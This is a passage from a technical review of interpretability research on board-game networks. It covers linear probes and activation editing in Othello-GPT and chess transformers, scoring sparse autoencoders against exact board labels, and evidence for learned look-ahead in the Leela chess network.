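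Lovering and colleagues point out that the program could also pass all the other tests without the specific concept, just by stopping an opponent who is about to complete a chain. The differences in pass rates between concepts suggest that the patterns matter too, but the differences were small. Lovering and colleagues did not check whether the program misplayed the same boards that the probes misclassified, or change any activations to see whether the moves changed.

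### Othello-GPT and the edited board

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) changed the activations of Othello-GPT, a small language model they had trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. In Othello, each move places a disc and turns over any opposing discs caught in a line between it and another of the player's discs. The model receives only a list of the squares played and must predict a legal next move. Its first choice is illegal 0.01 per cent of the time.

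The Othello board is a good concept to probe for because a short program can label every square exactly, but the colours are not in the input, and working them out means tracking which discs each move turns over. On the trained network, linear probes for whether a square was black, white or empty were wrong at least 20.4 per cent of the time, not much better than the 26.7 per cent on an untrained network. Neural network probes reduced the error to 1.7 per cent on the trained network but only to 25.4 per cent on the untrained one.

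Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board non-linearly. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that linear probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy when each disc was labelled as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent, instead of as black or white. Both sets of labels describe the board perfectly, but the earlier linear probes failed because they were trained to predict colour, while the model represents which player owns each disc. Whether a disc is black is an exclusive-or of whether it belongs to the player to move and whether White is to move, and a linear probe cannot compute an exclusive-or.

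Even a high score needs a floor to compare it with. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares Othello probes with a prediction that uses where the players placed their discs but ignores all the turning over. If $f$ is the accuracy of this prediction and $a$ is the accuracy of the probe, the share of the possible improvement that the probe achieves is

$$u = \frac{a - f}{1 - f}$$

For black and white labels, the linear probe's accuracy of 74.5 per cent gives $u = -0.30$, so it does worse than the simple prediction. A neural network probe with 89 per cent accuracy achieves only 45 per cent of the possible improvement. With labels relative to the player to move, the linear probe achieves 92 per cent, so its accuracy cannot come from disc placement alone. The necessary computation may not be very deep, though, since *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes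 succeed even on a single-layer Othello-GPT.

To test whether the model uses this board, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the probe's prediction for one square changed. They then compared the model's top $N$ moves with the $N$ legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal moves included and legal moves left out as errors. The edits reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 across 1,000 altered boards that could arise in a game, and from 2.59 to 0.06 across 1,000 that could not. Nanda and colleagues achieved 0.10 errors by adding the linear probe's direction for the desired state to the activations at each layer.

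The edits are far stronger evidence than probe accuracy that the model uses the board, because they produced almost exactly the right set of moves, even on boards that no legal game could reach. They don't show that the model always relies on the board. From about halfway through a game, Nanda and colleagues often found all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the model has simpler shortcuts for positions with few empty squares. Edits still worked late in the game, with 0.11 errors on average, so the model probably uses the board along with something else.

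A successful edit also does not show that a probe has found the only direction that works. *MetaOthello* (2026) examines models trained on several versions of Othello's rules at once. Directions from a probe for one version could edit the model's representation of the board in another version almost as well as directions from that version's own probe, even when the two sets of directions were only moderately similar.

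### Editing a chess transformer

*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models* (2026) applies the same approach to chess. The model is a 12-layer transformer trained on the moves of 94 million online games, and 99.9 per cent of the moves it suggests are legal. Linear probes identify the piece on each square.

In one example, White had a pawn on e4 and Black had one on d5. The model gave a 75.8 per cent probability to moving the e4 pawn, which could capture. The researchers then edited the activations as if Black's d-pawn were still on d7 and its e-pawn were on e5, blocking White's pawn. The probability of moving the e4 pawn became negligible, and the probability of moving the d2 pawn became 76 per cent.

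In the main experiment, each edit deleted the piece on the square the model was about to choose. The measure was the share of probability the model gave to moves that would be legal without that piece.

| Edit | Probability on legal moves, target board |
|---|---|
| None | 41.0% |
| Probe direction | 88.8% |

The edit raised the result from 41 to 89 per cent. The result was already 41 per cent without the edit because the model's most probable move receives about 60 per cent of the probability on average, and most of the rest goes to moves that remain legal when the piece disappears. An edit of the same length in a random direction left the most probable move unchanged 98.75 per cent of the time, so the size of the disturbance does not explain the effect.

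The measure is less demanding than the one for Othello because it does not penalise the model for leaving out legal moves. For example, if deleting a piece opens a line for a rook, a model could score well by not moving the deleted piece, even if it gave no probability to the rook's new moves.

Probe accuracy was also a poor guide to which layers to edit. Accuracy peaked at layers 7 and 8, but edits worked best between layers 3 and 7 and became less effective after that. The study attributes this decline to the model having already used the board to choose its move by the later layers. The best direction for reading a concept may not be the best for changing it either. In *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), edits to a street-navigation model along probe directions succeeded at most 59 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for directions calculated from average activations.

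### What a tablebase would add

The Othello and chess editing experiments have exact labels for the board and the legal moves, but not for who is winning. For chess endgames with few pieces, a tablebase provides that label too.

Tablebases let a researcher distinguish a probe that detects a concept from one that detects only the result. Suppose that in 90 per cent of the positions in an ending, White either has the opposition and wins or lacks it and does not win. A probe that detects only wins would then be 90 per cent accurate as a probe for the opposition. To avoid this, the researcher can divide the positions into four groups, according to whether White has the opposition and whether White wins, and take equal numbers from each. A probe that detects only wins is then right exactly half the time. This works only if all four groups contain enough positions.

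Other shortcuts would remain, such as the row on which a king stands. Because the list of positions is complete, the researcher can calculate exactly how well any simple rule predicts the concept, and use the best rule's accuracy as the baseline for the probe. For a control task like Hewitt and Liang's, the researcher could give each of the 3,612 placements of the two kings a random label that stays the same wherever the other pieces stand. A probe could learn those labels only by memorising king placements. Probes for the moves a network will play later need similar baselines.

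Exact results would also improve on the Elo measure, because after withholding a concept from training, a researcher could count the new network's mistakes separately in positions with and without it. General damage should raise the error rate in both groups, while losing the concept should raise it mainly in positions with the concept.

An editing experiment would have to start with positions the network already evaluates correctly. In the king-and-pawn ending, if the network uses the opposition correctly, removing the opposition from its activations should lower the value output when the pawn has no spare move and leave the output unchanged when the pawn has one. A fall in both cases would suggest that the probe's direction also carries information about who is winning. If the value changes in neither case, the network may be relying on something else, such as the key squares.

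## Testing sparse autoencoders against known board features

A sparse autoencoder can find concepts nobody thought to probe for, but its features are unlabeled, so it is hard to tell whether they are the right ones. Board games provide some of the missing labels.

### Training a sparse autoencoder

Let $x$ be the activations at one layer of a network. An encoder turns them into feature activations $f$, and a decoder uses $f$ to compute an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original:

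$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either off or has a positive strength. The columns of $W_d$ are the directions that the features stand for, each with length 1. There are usually many more features than activations. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|_2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

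The first term penalises errors in the approximation, the second penalises the total strength of the active features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Without the second term, a dictionary this large could reproduce the activations perfectly with meaningless features. Researchers hope that if only a few features can be active at once, they will correspond to separate concepts, but this needs checking because the formula doesn't refer to concepts.

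Researchers usually report two numbers for a sparse autoencoder trained on a language model. $L_0$ is the average number of active features. "Loss recovered" measures how well the network still predicts text when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$, where 1 means as well as with $x$ and 0 means no better than with the activations set to zero. A dictionary can do well on both even if nobody can make sense of its features. To score the features themselves, researchers would need a list of the features the network really has, which nobody has for text. Code can check a few facts about language, such as the first letter of a word, but it cannot compute the whole situation that a sentence describes.

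### Coverage and board reconstruction

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) uses two language models trained on board games, for which code can compute the full board state. One is Othello-GPT. The other has the same architecture, with eight layers and 512 activations per layer, and was trained on the text of 16 million human chess games. It receives moves such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3" one character at a time and is never given a board, yet 99.8 per cent of its moves are legal.

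Karvonen and colleagues define a board state property as a function that takes a board and returns 1 or 0. For chess, 768 of these properties have the form "there is a white knight on f3", one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares. Othello has 128, since a disc on any of its 64 squares belongs either to the player to move or to the opponent. They also define 140 chess properties about rules and strategy, such as whether there is a pin or whether the player to move can capture en passant.

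A feature has a strength, so it needs a cut-off before it can be compared with a yes-or-no property. Let $\phi_{i,t}(x)$ be 1 if feature $i$ exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum strength, and 0 otherwise. Its precision for a property is the share of positions with $\phi_{i,t} = 1$ that have the property, and its recall is the share of positions with the property that have $\phi_{i,t} = 1$. The $F_1$ score combines them as $2PR/(P+R)$. Coverage finds the best single feature for each property and averages the scores over the set $G$ of properties:

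$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{g \in G} \max_t \max_i F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g)$$

Board reconstruction lets features work together. Using 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues recorded which properties each feature indicates with a precision of at least 0.95. On 1,000 other games, they predicted that a property was present whenever at least one of its recorded features was active. If $\hat{b}_t(x)$ is the board predicted in this way and $b(x)$ is the real one, the score over a test set $D$ is

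$$\text{Rec} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \max_t F_1(\hat{b}_t(x);\, b(x))$$

An example with invented numbers shows how the two scores can differ. Suppose there are 70 positions and only two properties, a white knight on f3 and a white pawn on e4. Both pieces are present in 20 positions, only the knight in another 20, and only the pawn in the remaining 30. The dictionary has three features, and the threshold is zero.

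| Feature (invented) | Active in | $F_1$, knight on f3 | $F_1$, pawn on e4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | the 20 positions with both pieces | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| B | the 20 positions with only the knight | 0.67 | 0 |
| C | 25 of the 30 positions with only the pawn | 0 | 0.67 |

Feature A, for example, has a precision of 1 for the knight, but it is active in only 20 of the 40 positions with a knight, so its recall is 0.5 and its $F_1$ is 0.67. The best score for each property is 0.67, so coverage is also 0.67. For reconstruction, A or B indicates the knight and A or C indicates the pawn. This gives the right board in 65 positions and an empty board in the other five, so the score is 65/70, or 0.93. (A real test would use separate games to choose the features.)

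### Scores on chess and Othello

For each game, Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders, with either 4,096 or 8,192 features, on the activations after the sixth layer. The table gives the best scores for pieces on squares. The first row comes from autoencoders trained on copies of the networks with random weights.

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
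|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders received no information about the board, so scores of 0.85 and 0.95 are impressive. Untrained networks scored low, which shows that most of the performance comes from what the networks learned. The exact figures are uncertain because another table in the paper gives lower chess scores for the same properties, 0.67 for reconstruction and 0.41 for coverage.

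Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many features stand for combinations of pieces, like feature A in the example. *How GPT learns layer by layer* (2025) cites a 2024 report that, according to its title, found only 9 of 180 board state features in Othello-GPT with sparse autoencoders. That count required single features to match single squares, so features that stand for combinations may explain why it was so low.

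It is unclear what coverage a perfect dictionary should have. If the chess network represents a common arrangement of pieces as a single feature, a faithful dictionary would do the same and score below 1. The gap in board reconstruction between the autoencoders and the linear probes is easier to interpret, since the probes show that the information is in the network's activations. But part of that gap may come from the rule for rebuilding the board, which ignores every feature with a precision below 0.95.

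### Comparing dictionary designs

Coverage and reconstruction were meant to measure progress in training methods, and they show a difference that the usual metrics do not. Dictionaries with 4,096 and 8,192 features looked equally good on $L_0$ and loss recovered, but the larger ones had better coverage and reconstruction. Coverage somewhat favours large dictionaries, though, because it takes the best match among all the features.

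Karvonen and colleagues also used the scores to test a new training method, p-annealing. It replaces $f_i$ in the penalty with $f_i^p$ and lowers $p$ from 1 to 0.2 during training, which brings the penalty closer to a count of active features. Standard autoencoders trained this way had about the same coverage as gated autoencoders, which need 50 per cent more computation to run.

A later design, the Matryoshka sparse autoencoder, did not stand out. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) aims to fix absorption, in which a general feature fails to respond in some cases because more specific features respond instead. In one example, a feature for female words stops responding to "Lily" because another feature responds to that name. The autoencoder contains nested dictionaries, each of which has to reproduce the activations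 without the larger ones, so the smallest has to keep the general features. On a language model with two billion parameters, its absorption rate was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard design.

Bussmann and colleagues found no significant difference between their design and four others on the board-game scores, except that theirs did slightly worse when many features were active. This is surprising, because absorption should lower coverage. Feature B in the example is off whenever the pawn is also present, which halves its recall. Either absorption is not what keeps coverage low in the chess model, or the scores are not sensitive enough to show the improvement. Bussmann and colleagues give more weight to their language model results, partly because the chess model is so small that 150 active features take up a large share of its capacity.

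*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found much larger differences on Othello-GPT. It compared eight types of dictionary, each with 8,192 features, using versions with similar average numbers of active features (184 to 260). Reconstruction scores ranged from 0.464 to 0.938.

These results are compatible with those of Bussmann and colleagues, who compared each design's best scores and found that they usually occurred with fewer than about 150 active features. Cao and colleagues chose versions by sparsity rather than by score, so a low score may mean only that a design works badly with about 220 active features. Five of their eight dictionaries also came from Karvonen's collection, and they trained the other three on rescaled activations, so they caution that the eight are not on the same input scale.

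The main aim of one study was to detect illegal moves from how far the activations shift between one move and the next. The area under the ROC curve was 0.68 with the raw activations and 0.75 with the best dictionary, which came from a gated sparse autoencoder. A dictionary can therefore be judged by how much it helps with a task that has exact labels, as well as by how well its features match a list of known board features.

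Cao and colleagues also point out that the scoring code for Othello leaves out the 64 properties for empty squares but still divides by all 192, so coverage cannot exceed 0.667. If the published score of 0.52 came from the same calculation, the average over the 128 remaining properties would be 0.78, and single features would match single squares much better than the table suggests.

Other researchers have adopted the method. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (2025) uses the same 768 chess properties and coverage formula. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes autoencoders for Maia-2, a network that predicts human chess moves. The training procedure keeps the version whose best features most closely match 93 labelled chess concepts, since low reconstruction error alone would not show that the features represent chess concepts. Because those 93 concepts are used to choose the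 autoencoder, a score on them is no longer an independent test, and the study uses a separate set of concepts for its later experiments.

### High scores from the move list

A feature can match a board property even if the network does not represent the board. Early in a game most pieces have not moved, so the length of the text so far predicts much of the board. Karvonen and colleagues therefore excluded pieces on their starting squares. Without them, an autoencoder on the first layer of the chess model, where probes find very little information about the board, has a reconstruction score of 0.01. Including them raises the score to 0.52.

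Some of the rules and strategy properties have a similar problem. The table compares the best coverage on the trained chess network with the best on the untrained one.

| Property | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| player to move has a queen | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| player to move has both bishops | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| player to move can give check | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| there is a pin | 0.33 | 0.25 |
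| player to move has a fork | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| en passant capture is available | 0.90 | 0.06 |
| player to move is in check | 1.00 | 0.13 |

The score of 0.96 for having a queen is only slightly higher than the 0.93 for a network that has learned nothing. Players usually have their queens early in the game and often lose them later, so the length of the text is a good predictor of whether a player still has one. $F_1$ also tends to be higher for common properties, because a feature that was always active would score 0.95 for any property present in 90 per cent of positions. The en passant result is far more convincing.

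The perfect score for check may come from chess notation, which marks a checking move with a plus sign. The network could carry that character forward to the next move number, where Karvonen and colleagues take their measurements. The untrained network scores badly because it has not learned to do this, so comparing it with the trained network does not rule out this shortcut. A better control would remove the plus signs from the training games and test whether the feature still appears.

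### Features that are not on the list

A dictionary can also score badly because it contains real features that are not on the list. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their list for Othello contains only discs on squares, while *How GPT learns layer by layer* reports features for disc stability, meaning whether a disc is safe from being flipped.

One way around this is to start with the features and look for a rule that describes each one. *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Zhang, 2026) does this for a six-layer network trained on random games of 6 × 6 Othello. Zhang wrote roughly 700 yes-or-no descriptions of the board and the game so far, then fitted a decision tree for each feature to predict when it is active. The thesis covers sparse autoencoders and transcoders. A transcoder is a dictionary trained to replace part of a layer's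 computation. The table shows how many features have a tree with an $F_1$ above 0.99.

| Layer | Autoencoder features | Transcoder features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.8% | 58.1% |
| 1 | 28.2% | 16.7% |
| 2 | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| 3 | 15.4% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 10.2% | 4.1% |
| 5 | 6.8% | 1.8% |

To test whether more complicated rules would help, Zhang also fitted random forests of 100 trees each. For 20 per cent of autoencoder features and 13 per cent of transcoder features, neither method reached 0.9. Zhang concludes that the descriptions are the limiting factor. That is plausible, but some of these features may not correspond to any concept, and a longer list of descriptions would not help explain them.

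Zhang argues that poor training cannot be the reason, because the network still predicts legal moves almost perfectly when a dictionary replaces its activations. But Zhang trained the dictionaries to preserve the network's predictions, with no penalty for changing the activations. A dictionary could therefore produce activations unlike the original ones that still lead to the right moves, and its features would then be little evidence of how the original network works.

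The $F_1$ scores may also be too high for ordinary play, because Zhang collected equal numbers of positions with each feature active and inactive. Suppose a feature is active in 1 per cent of ordinary positions, and its tree identifies all of them but also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. The tree's $F_1$ is above 0.99 on balanced data, but in ordinary play about half of the positions it flags are false positives.

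Many of the best-explained features only restate the move list. One is active exactly when nobody has played on square 8, and its tree has a perfect score. Such features may still be useful to the network, since a player cannot use a square twice. When Zhang switched off a similar feature for square 16, the probability of a move there fell by more than 90 per cent at all 14 points where it was legal. So a feature that repeats the input can be part of the mechanism, although Zhang ran all of these interventions on a single game.

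### Solved values in tic-tac-toe

Nearly all of these labels come from the rules and the visible board. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* by Nagar and Tan (2026) is an exception. It uses tic-tac-toe, which is small enough to solve completely. Nagar and Tan trained three small language models by rewarding correct answers, and labelled all 5,478 legal positions. Some labels, such as whose turn it is, can be read from the prompt, but the "strategic situation" labels, such as a guaranteed win, depend on a search to the end of the game.

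Nagar and Tan trained their autoencoders on ordinary web text, because autoencoders trained only on tic-tac-toe might reflect the positions in their training data more than the model. They used selected features to rebuild the activations for each position, drew a two-dimensional map of the results, and measured how well each set of labels separated along the map's main axis. They also trained probes on the original activations. The results below are for the largest model, before and after training raised its accuracy in choosing the best move from 8 to 72 per cent.

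| Label | Separation on the map, before → after | Probe's area under the ROC curve, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| whose turn it is | 5,285 → 316 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| stage of the game | 274 → 2,330 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| strategic situation | 82 → 194 | 0.69 → 0.68 |

The probes show that the model loses none of its information about whose turn it is. The map is a poor guide to what the activations contain, because on the map the model seems to lose most of this information. The two methods roughly agree that information about the strategic situation is weak before training and hardly improves. Nagar and Tan conclude that the model gets better by making more use of what is already in the prompt.

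That conclusion may be too strong. They read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model writes out its reasoning, so they would miss anything it computes while writing. The strategic labels also mix positions with different outcomes. "Must block" includes both positions that a block saves and positions that are lost anyway, so a model that distinguished wins, draws and losses perfectly would not match the labels exactly.

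Activation patching gave clearer evidence of where the model selects its move. Nagar and Tan took 100 pairs of positions with different best moves and copied activations from one position to the other at the point where the model gives its answer. After patching at layer 25 of 28, the model chose the other position's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without patching. Patching at layers 13, 17 or 21 had no effect. The map describes layer 12, so the changes it shows may have little to do with how the model picks a move.

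Small chess endings would allow a similar test on a network trained on chess, with "White wins" as one of the board properties. A feature that was always active would have an $F_1$ of 0.65 even in a balanced ending such as rook against knight, where White wins about half of the positions, so a feature that represents wins would need a much higher score.

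## Testing claims about circuits and look-ahead in chess networks

Circuit analysis is the study of how a network uses the information it represents. In chess, much of this research concerns whether Leela's network looks ahead, that is, whether it works out possible later moves in a single pass, without any search, and uses them to choose its next move.

### Evidence that Leela looks ahead

In 2024, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues argued in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the chess network Leela looks ahead to future moves in at least some positions. The alternative is that it relies on heuristics, such as recognising a promising square for a knight from the arrangement of the pieces. The version they studied is a 15-layer transformer with separate activations for each of the 64 squares. It scores a move using only the final activations on the squares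 where the piece starts and lands, so they guessed that it might also store information about future moves on the squares those moves involve.

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White mates by moving a rook to h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as one move, so h4 is the landing square of the third move.

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line. They used a much smaller network, with 390,000 parameters, to remove puzzles that simple heuristics could solve. They kept a puzzle only if the small network gave each of the solver's moves a probability of 10 per cent or less and Leela gave each of them at least 50 per cent. The small network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50 per cent, so that the line was predictable.

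This left 22,500 puzzles. In 83 per cent of them, compared with 47 per cent of the original puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The results therefore apply to sharp tactics that Leela gets right, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that it looks ahead in every position.

For activation patching, Jenner and colleagues needed a slightly different version of each board, which they call the corrupted board. A program generated a few hundred candidates by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving another piece. It kept those where Leela's probability for the original solution fell below 10 per cent but the small network's output hardly changed, and discarded any that Leela rated much better for the solver. From the rest, it chose the candidate that changed the small network's move probabilities least.

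"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" describes an experiment in which Leela ran on the original board with the activations for one square in one layer replaced by those from the corrupted board. The experiment measured the effect on the log odds of the correct move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability. Replacing the activations for the third move's landing square in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The largest effect among the other 61 squares, which exclude the corrupted square and the first move's landing square, averaged 0.55.

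The result is good evidence that the third move's landing square holds information the network needs, but weaker evidence that this information concerns a future move. In the example, a heuristic that marked h4 as a dangerous square for Black would also make that square important.

Jenner and colleagues then looked for the components that move this information. Attention head 12 in layer 12 (L12H12) has 4,096 attention entries, each of which sets how much one square receives from another. In 29.8 per cent of puzzles, the largest entry carries information from the third move's landing square to the first's. Setting that entry to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, and usually had a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 entries together.

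This intervention is precise, but it does not show what information the entry carries. The effect is also specific to certain tactics. When the first two moves land on different squares, zeroing the other 4,095 entries has a larger effect than zeroing this one.

A test of "piece movement heads" is probably the most specific evidence. Jenner and colleagues found 78 attention heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When a rook made the third move, they blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square it landed on, except back to the square it came from. In 60 per cent of puzzles with lines longer than three moves, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. A general signal that the square is important would not easily explain why the effect depends on which piece will arrive there.

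The last test was a probe. Given the first move's landing square $t_1$, it estimates the probability that the third move will land on square $y$:

$$P(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \text{softmax}_y\big[(U h_y)^\top (V h_{t_1})\big]$$

Here $h_y$ is the activation vector for square $y$, $U$ and $V$ are learned matrices, and softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. The formula omits a constant that does not affect the result. Using activations from after layer 12, the probe was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for a copy of Leela with random weights.

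The probe's accuracy shows that the third move is easy to read from the trained network's activations. But the random copy is a weak baseline, because it has learned nothing about attacks or exposed kings. A fairer comparison would train the same probe on the small network, which usually misses these solutions. If that probe also did well, the third move would often be predictable without working out the line.

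Jenner and colleagues did not explain step by step how Leela might look ahead, or test whether it compares several lines of play.

### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis of the same network to later moves. Cruz labels puzzles by where the moves land. In a 112 puzzle, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another, while in a 123 puzzle all three squares differ. L12H12 is easily the most important head in 112 puzzles, but no head has a strong effect in 123 puzzles. L12H12 also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while a different head, L12H17, seems more active in other lines.

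In longer puzzles, L12H12 appears to carry information back from the fifth move as well as the third. Cruz suggests that the head responds to a pattern, such as a capture followed by a move elsewhere, whether it comes early or late in the line. Probes also detected the seventh move's landing square more accurately than probes on a random network did, but their accuracy was low.

This limit is relevant to the pawn ending in which Leela's policy correctly pushes a pawn to d4. The queen check that justifies the push comes on the fifteenth move, counting each player's turn separately. If the network in that study has a similar limit, something other than the check probably leads it to push the pawn.

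Cruz also tested 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two good first moves a probability of about one half. Patching the third move's landing square in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. This is expected if the network compares lines, but it could also happen if the network recognises two competing tactical patterns. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

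### Correct solutions that the network discards

Elias Sandmann, Sebastian Lapuschkin and Wojciech Samek tested whether look-ahead determines Leela's move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, they read a policy out of each layer by zeroing everything that later layers would add and passing the result through the network's usual policy output. They had to adapt this technique, known as the logit lens, because Leela rescales its activations after every step.

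The policies improve with depth. In a tournament between them, playing strength was 351 Elo for the input alone, 1,117 for layer 11, 1,670 for layer 13 and 2,268 for the full network, with layers numbered from 0 to 14. The middle layers' ranking of the moves has almost no correlation with the final ranking.

Sandmann and colleagues then searched for puzzles in which the correct move is the top choice at some earlier layer but not in the final output. They used the same filters as Jenner and colleagues and also required the full network to find the solver's later moves once the earlier ones had been played. They found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

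With so many layers to choose from, the correct move might sometimes come top for a poor reason. In the forgotten puzzles, 77 per cent of the correct moves are checks, and 87 per cent of the solutions involve a sacrifice. A layer that simply liked checks would find many of them without looking ahead. Several results suggest that this is not the whole explanation:

| Test | Result on forgotten puzzles |
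|---|---|
| Correct move still on top after the last attention step | 63.4% |
| Log odds fall by more than 1.5 when the L12H12 entry is zeroed | more than 10% |
| That entry matters more than the other 4,095 together | 61.6% |
| Best accuracy of the probe for the third move | 79% (90% on solved puzzles) |

Patching also gave a pattern similar to that in solved puzzles. The most direct test used forgotten puzzles where patching indicated look-ahead and the correct move ranked first at layer 13. Zeroing the L12H12 entry made the move lose first place in 29.9 per cent of these puzzles, so in those cases look-ahead helped produce a solution that the last layer then discarded. In the other 70 per cent, different heads may carry the same information, or the move may rank first for another reason. There is therefore strong evidence that look-ahead solves many of these puzzles, but not that it solves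 all 8,648.

The network's value output rates the position after the correct move above the position after the network's own choice in 97.0 per cent of forgotten puzzles. But researchers get these ratings by making each move and running the network again, so the ratings are not evidence of what the network computed on the original board.

In 68.3 per cent of forgotten puzzles, Leela replaces the solution with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that a learned preference for safe play was responsible. For each layer $\ell$, they calculated how the policy $\pi_\ell$ would change a concept $c$ on average:

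$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,[c(s_m) - c(s)]$$

where $s$ is the current position and $s_m$ is the position after move $m$. The concepts were terms from Stockfish 8's hand-written evaluation, such as king safety and threats. Early and middle layers favour moves that create threats, while later layers give more weight to protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

They then steered the network by adding a direction to its activations that reduced the influence of one of these concepts on the final policy. The best setting reduced the influence of the opponent's threats at layer 13. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 that the original had missed and missed 129 that the original had solved, which raised the share solved from 88.6 to about 92.4 per cent. The same setting recovered 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which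 had not been used to choose it. Random directions had a much smaller effect.

This is good causal evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the mistakes. But with steering, the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the general puzzles that no layer had solved, so steering does more than recover discarded solutions. Puzzle solutions are often aggressive, so making a network more aggressive will tend to help it solve them. A harder test would include similar positions in which the tempting sacrifice fails.

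The training objective does not explain the mistakes. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, and on average it gave the correct move 93.1 per cent of its visits. In normal play, Leela also finds these solutions with enough search, though it would need less search if it used the policy from layer 13. On puzzles the network already solves, however, the last layer makes the search more efficient.

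A researcher who correctly identified look-ahead in Leela could still predict the wrong move, because other parts of the network can override the look-ahead result. To explain the output, a circuit analysis has to include the components that combine look-ahead with other preferences. For the same reason, a wrong move is weak evidence that the network failed to find the right one.

Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in all the other Leela networks they checked, but ran the causal tests on only one network. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), which fine-tunes the Leela network BT4, draws on these results but notes that they come from a different, smaller network.

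### Sparse features and missed checkmates

Lin, Jin and colleagues analysed BT4 itself in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They trained sparse replacements for the whole network instead of starting with a hypothesis about look-ahead. Transcoders approximate the feed-forward parts, which process each square separately. Low-rank sparse attention modules, or Lorsas, approximate the parts that move information between squares.

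To test what the features stand for, Lin and colleagues wrote a rule for each of 21 example features and calculated the feature's precision and recall, counting squares instead of whole positions.

| Feature's label | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| own pawn | 100% | 100% |
| own pawn can capture a piece | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| square that own bishop can reach (layer 8) | 98.7% | 85.8% |
| square that an opposing rook defends along its rank | 99.3% | 23.8% |
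| square where own queen or rook can give checkmate | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| square where the opposing queen threatens mate in one | 67.0% | 10.0% |

The rules are exact, but they test the label rather than the feature's role in the network. The label in the fifth row mentions checkmate, while its rule only requires a check. Lin and colleagues suggest that low recall often occurs because the network splits a concept among several more specific features. In that case, removing the feature in the last row would reveal little about how the network handles most mating threats. Lin and colleagues chose the 21 features as interpretable examples, so the table does not show what share of all features a simple rule can describe.

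Next, they removed features one at a time and measured the effect on a move's probability and on later features. They used these effects to draw a graph of the features that lead to a move. Their main example is a position where White can mate at once by taking a pawn on h7 with the queen. BT4 assigns a probability of only 28.8 per cent to the mate and 35.8 per cent to a pawn capture on g7.

| Intervention | Probability of the mate |
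|---|---|
| None | 28.8% |
| Stop three features carrying information from White's bishop to h7 | 23.4% |
| Copy the "defended by a rook" feature from g7 to h7 | 9.3% |
| Remove White's pawn on g2 from the board | 91.7% |
| Switch off the "own pawn" feature on g2 | 90.6% |

Copying the rook feature is an especially informative test. The network then responds as if a Black rook defended h7. With a rook defending that square, the queen capture would no longer be mate, and its probability falls as expected.

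The last two rows match closely, which is strong evidence that the network uses the feature to detect the g2 pawn. It is less clear why an irrelevant pawn should make the network miss a checkmate. Lin and colleagues argue that the pawn leads the network to give too much weight to defence. To support this, they changed two later features in the proposed chain. Changing the first raised the probability of the mate by 3.6 percentage points, and changing the second lowered the probability of the pawn capture by 3.2 points. Removing the pawn raises the probability of the mate by 63 points, so the chain probably accounts for only a small part of the effect.

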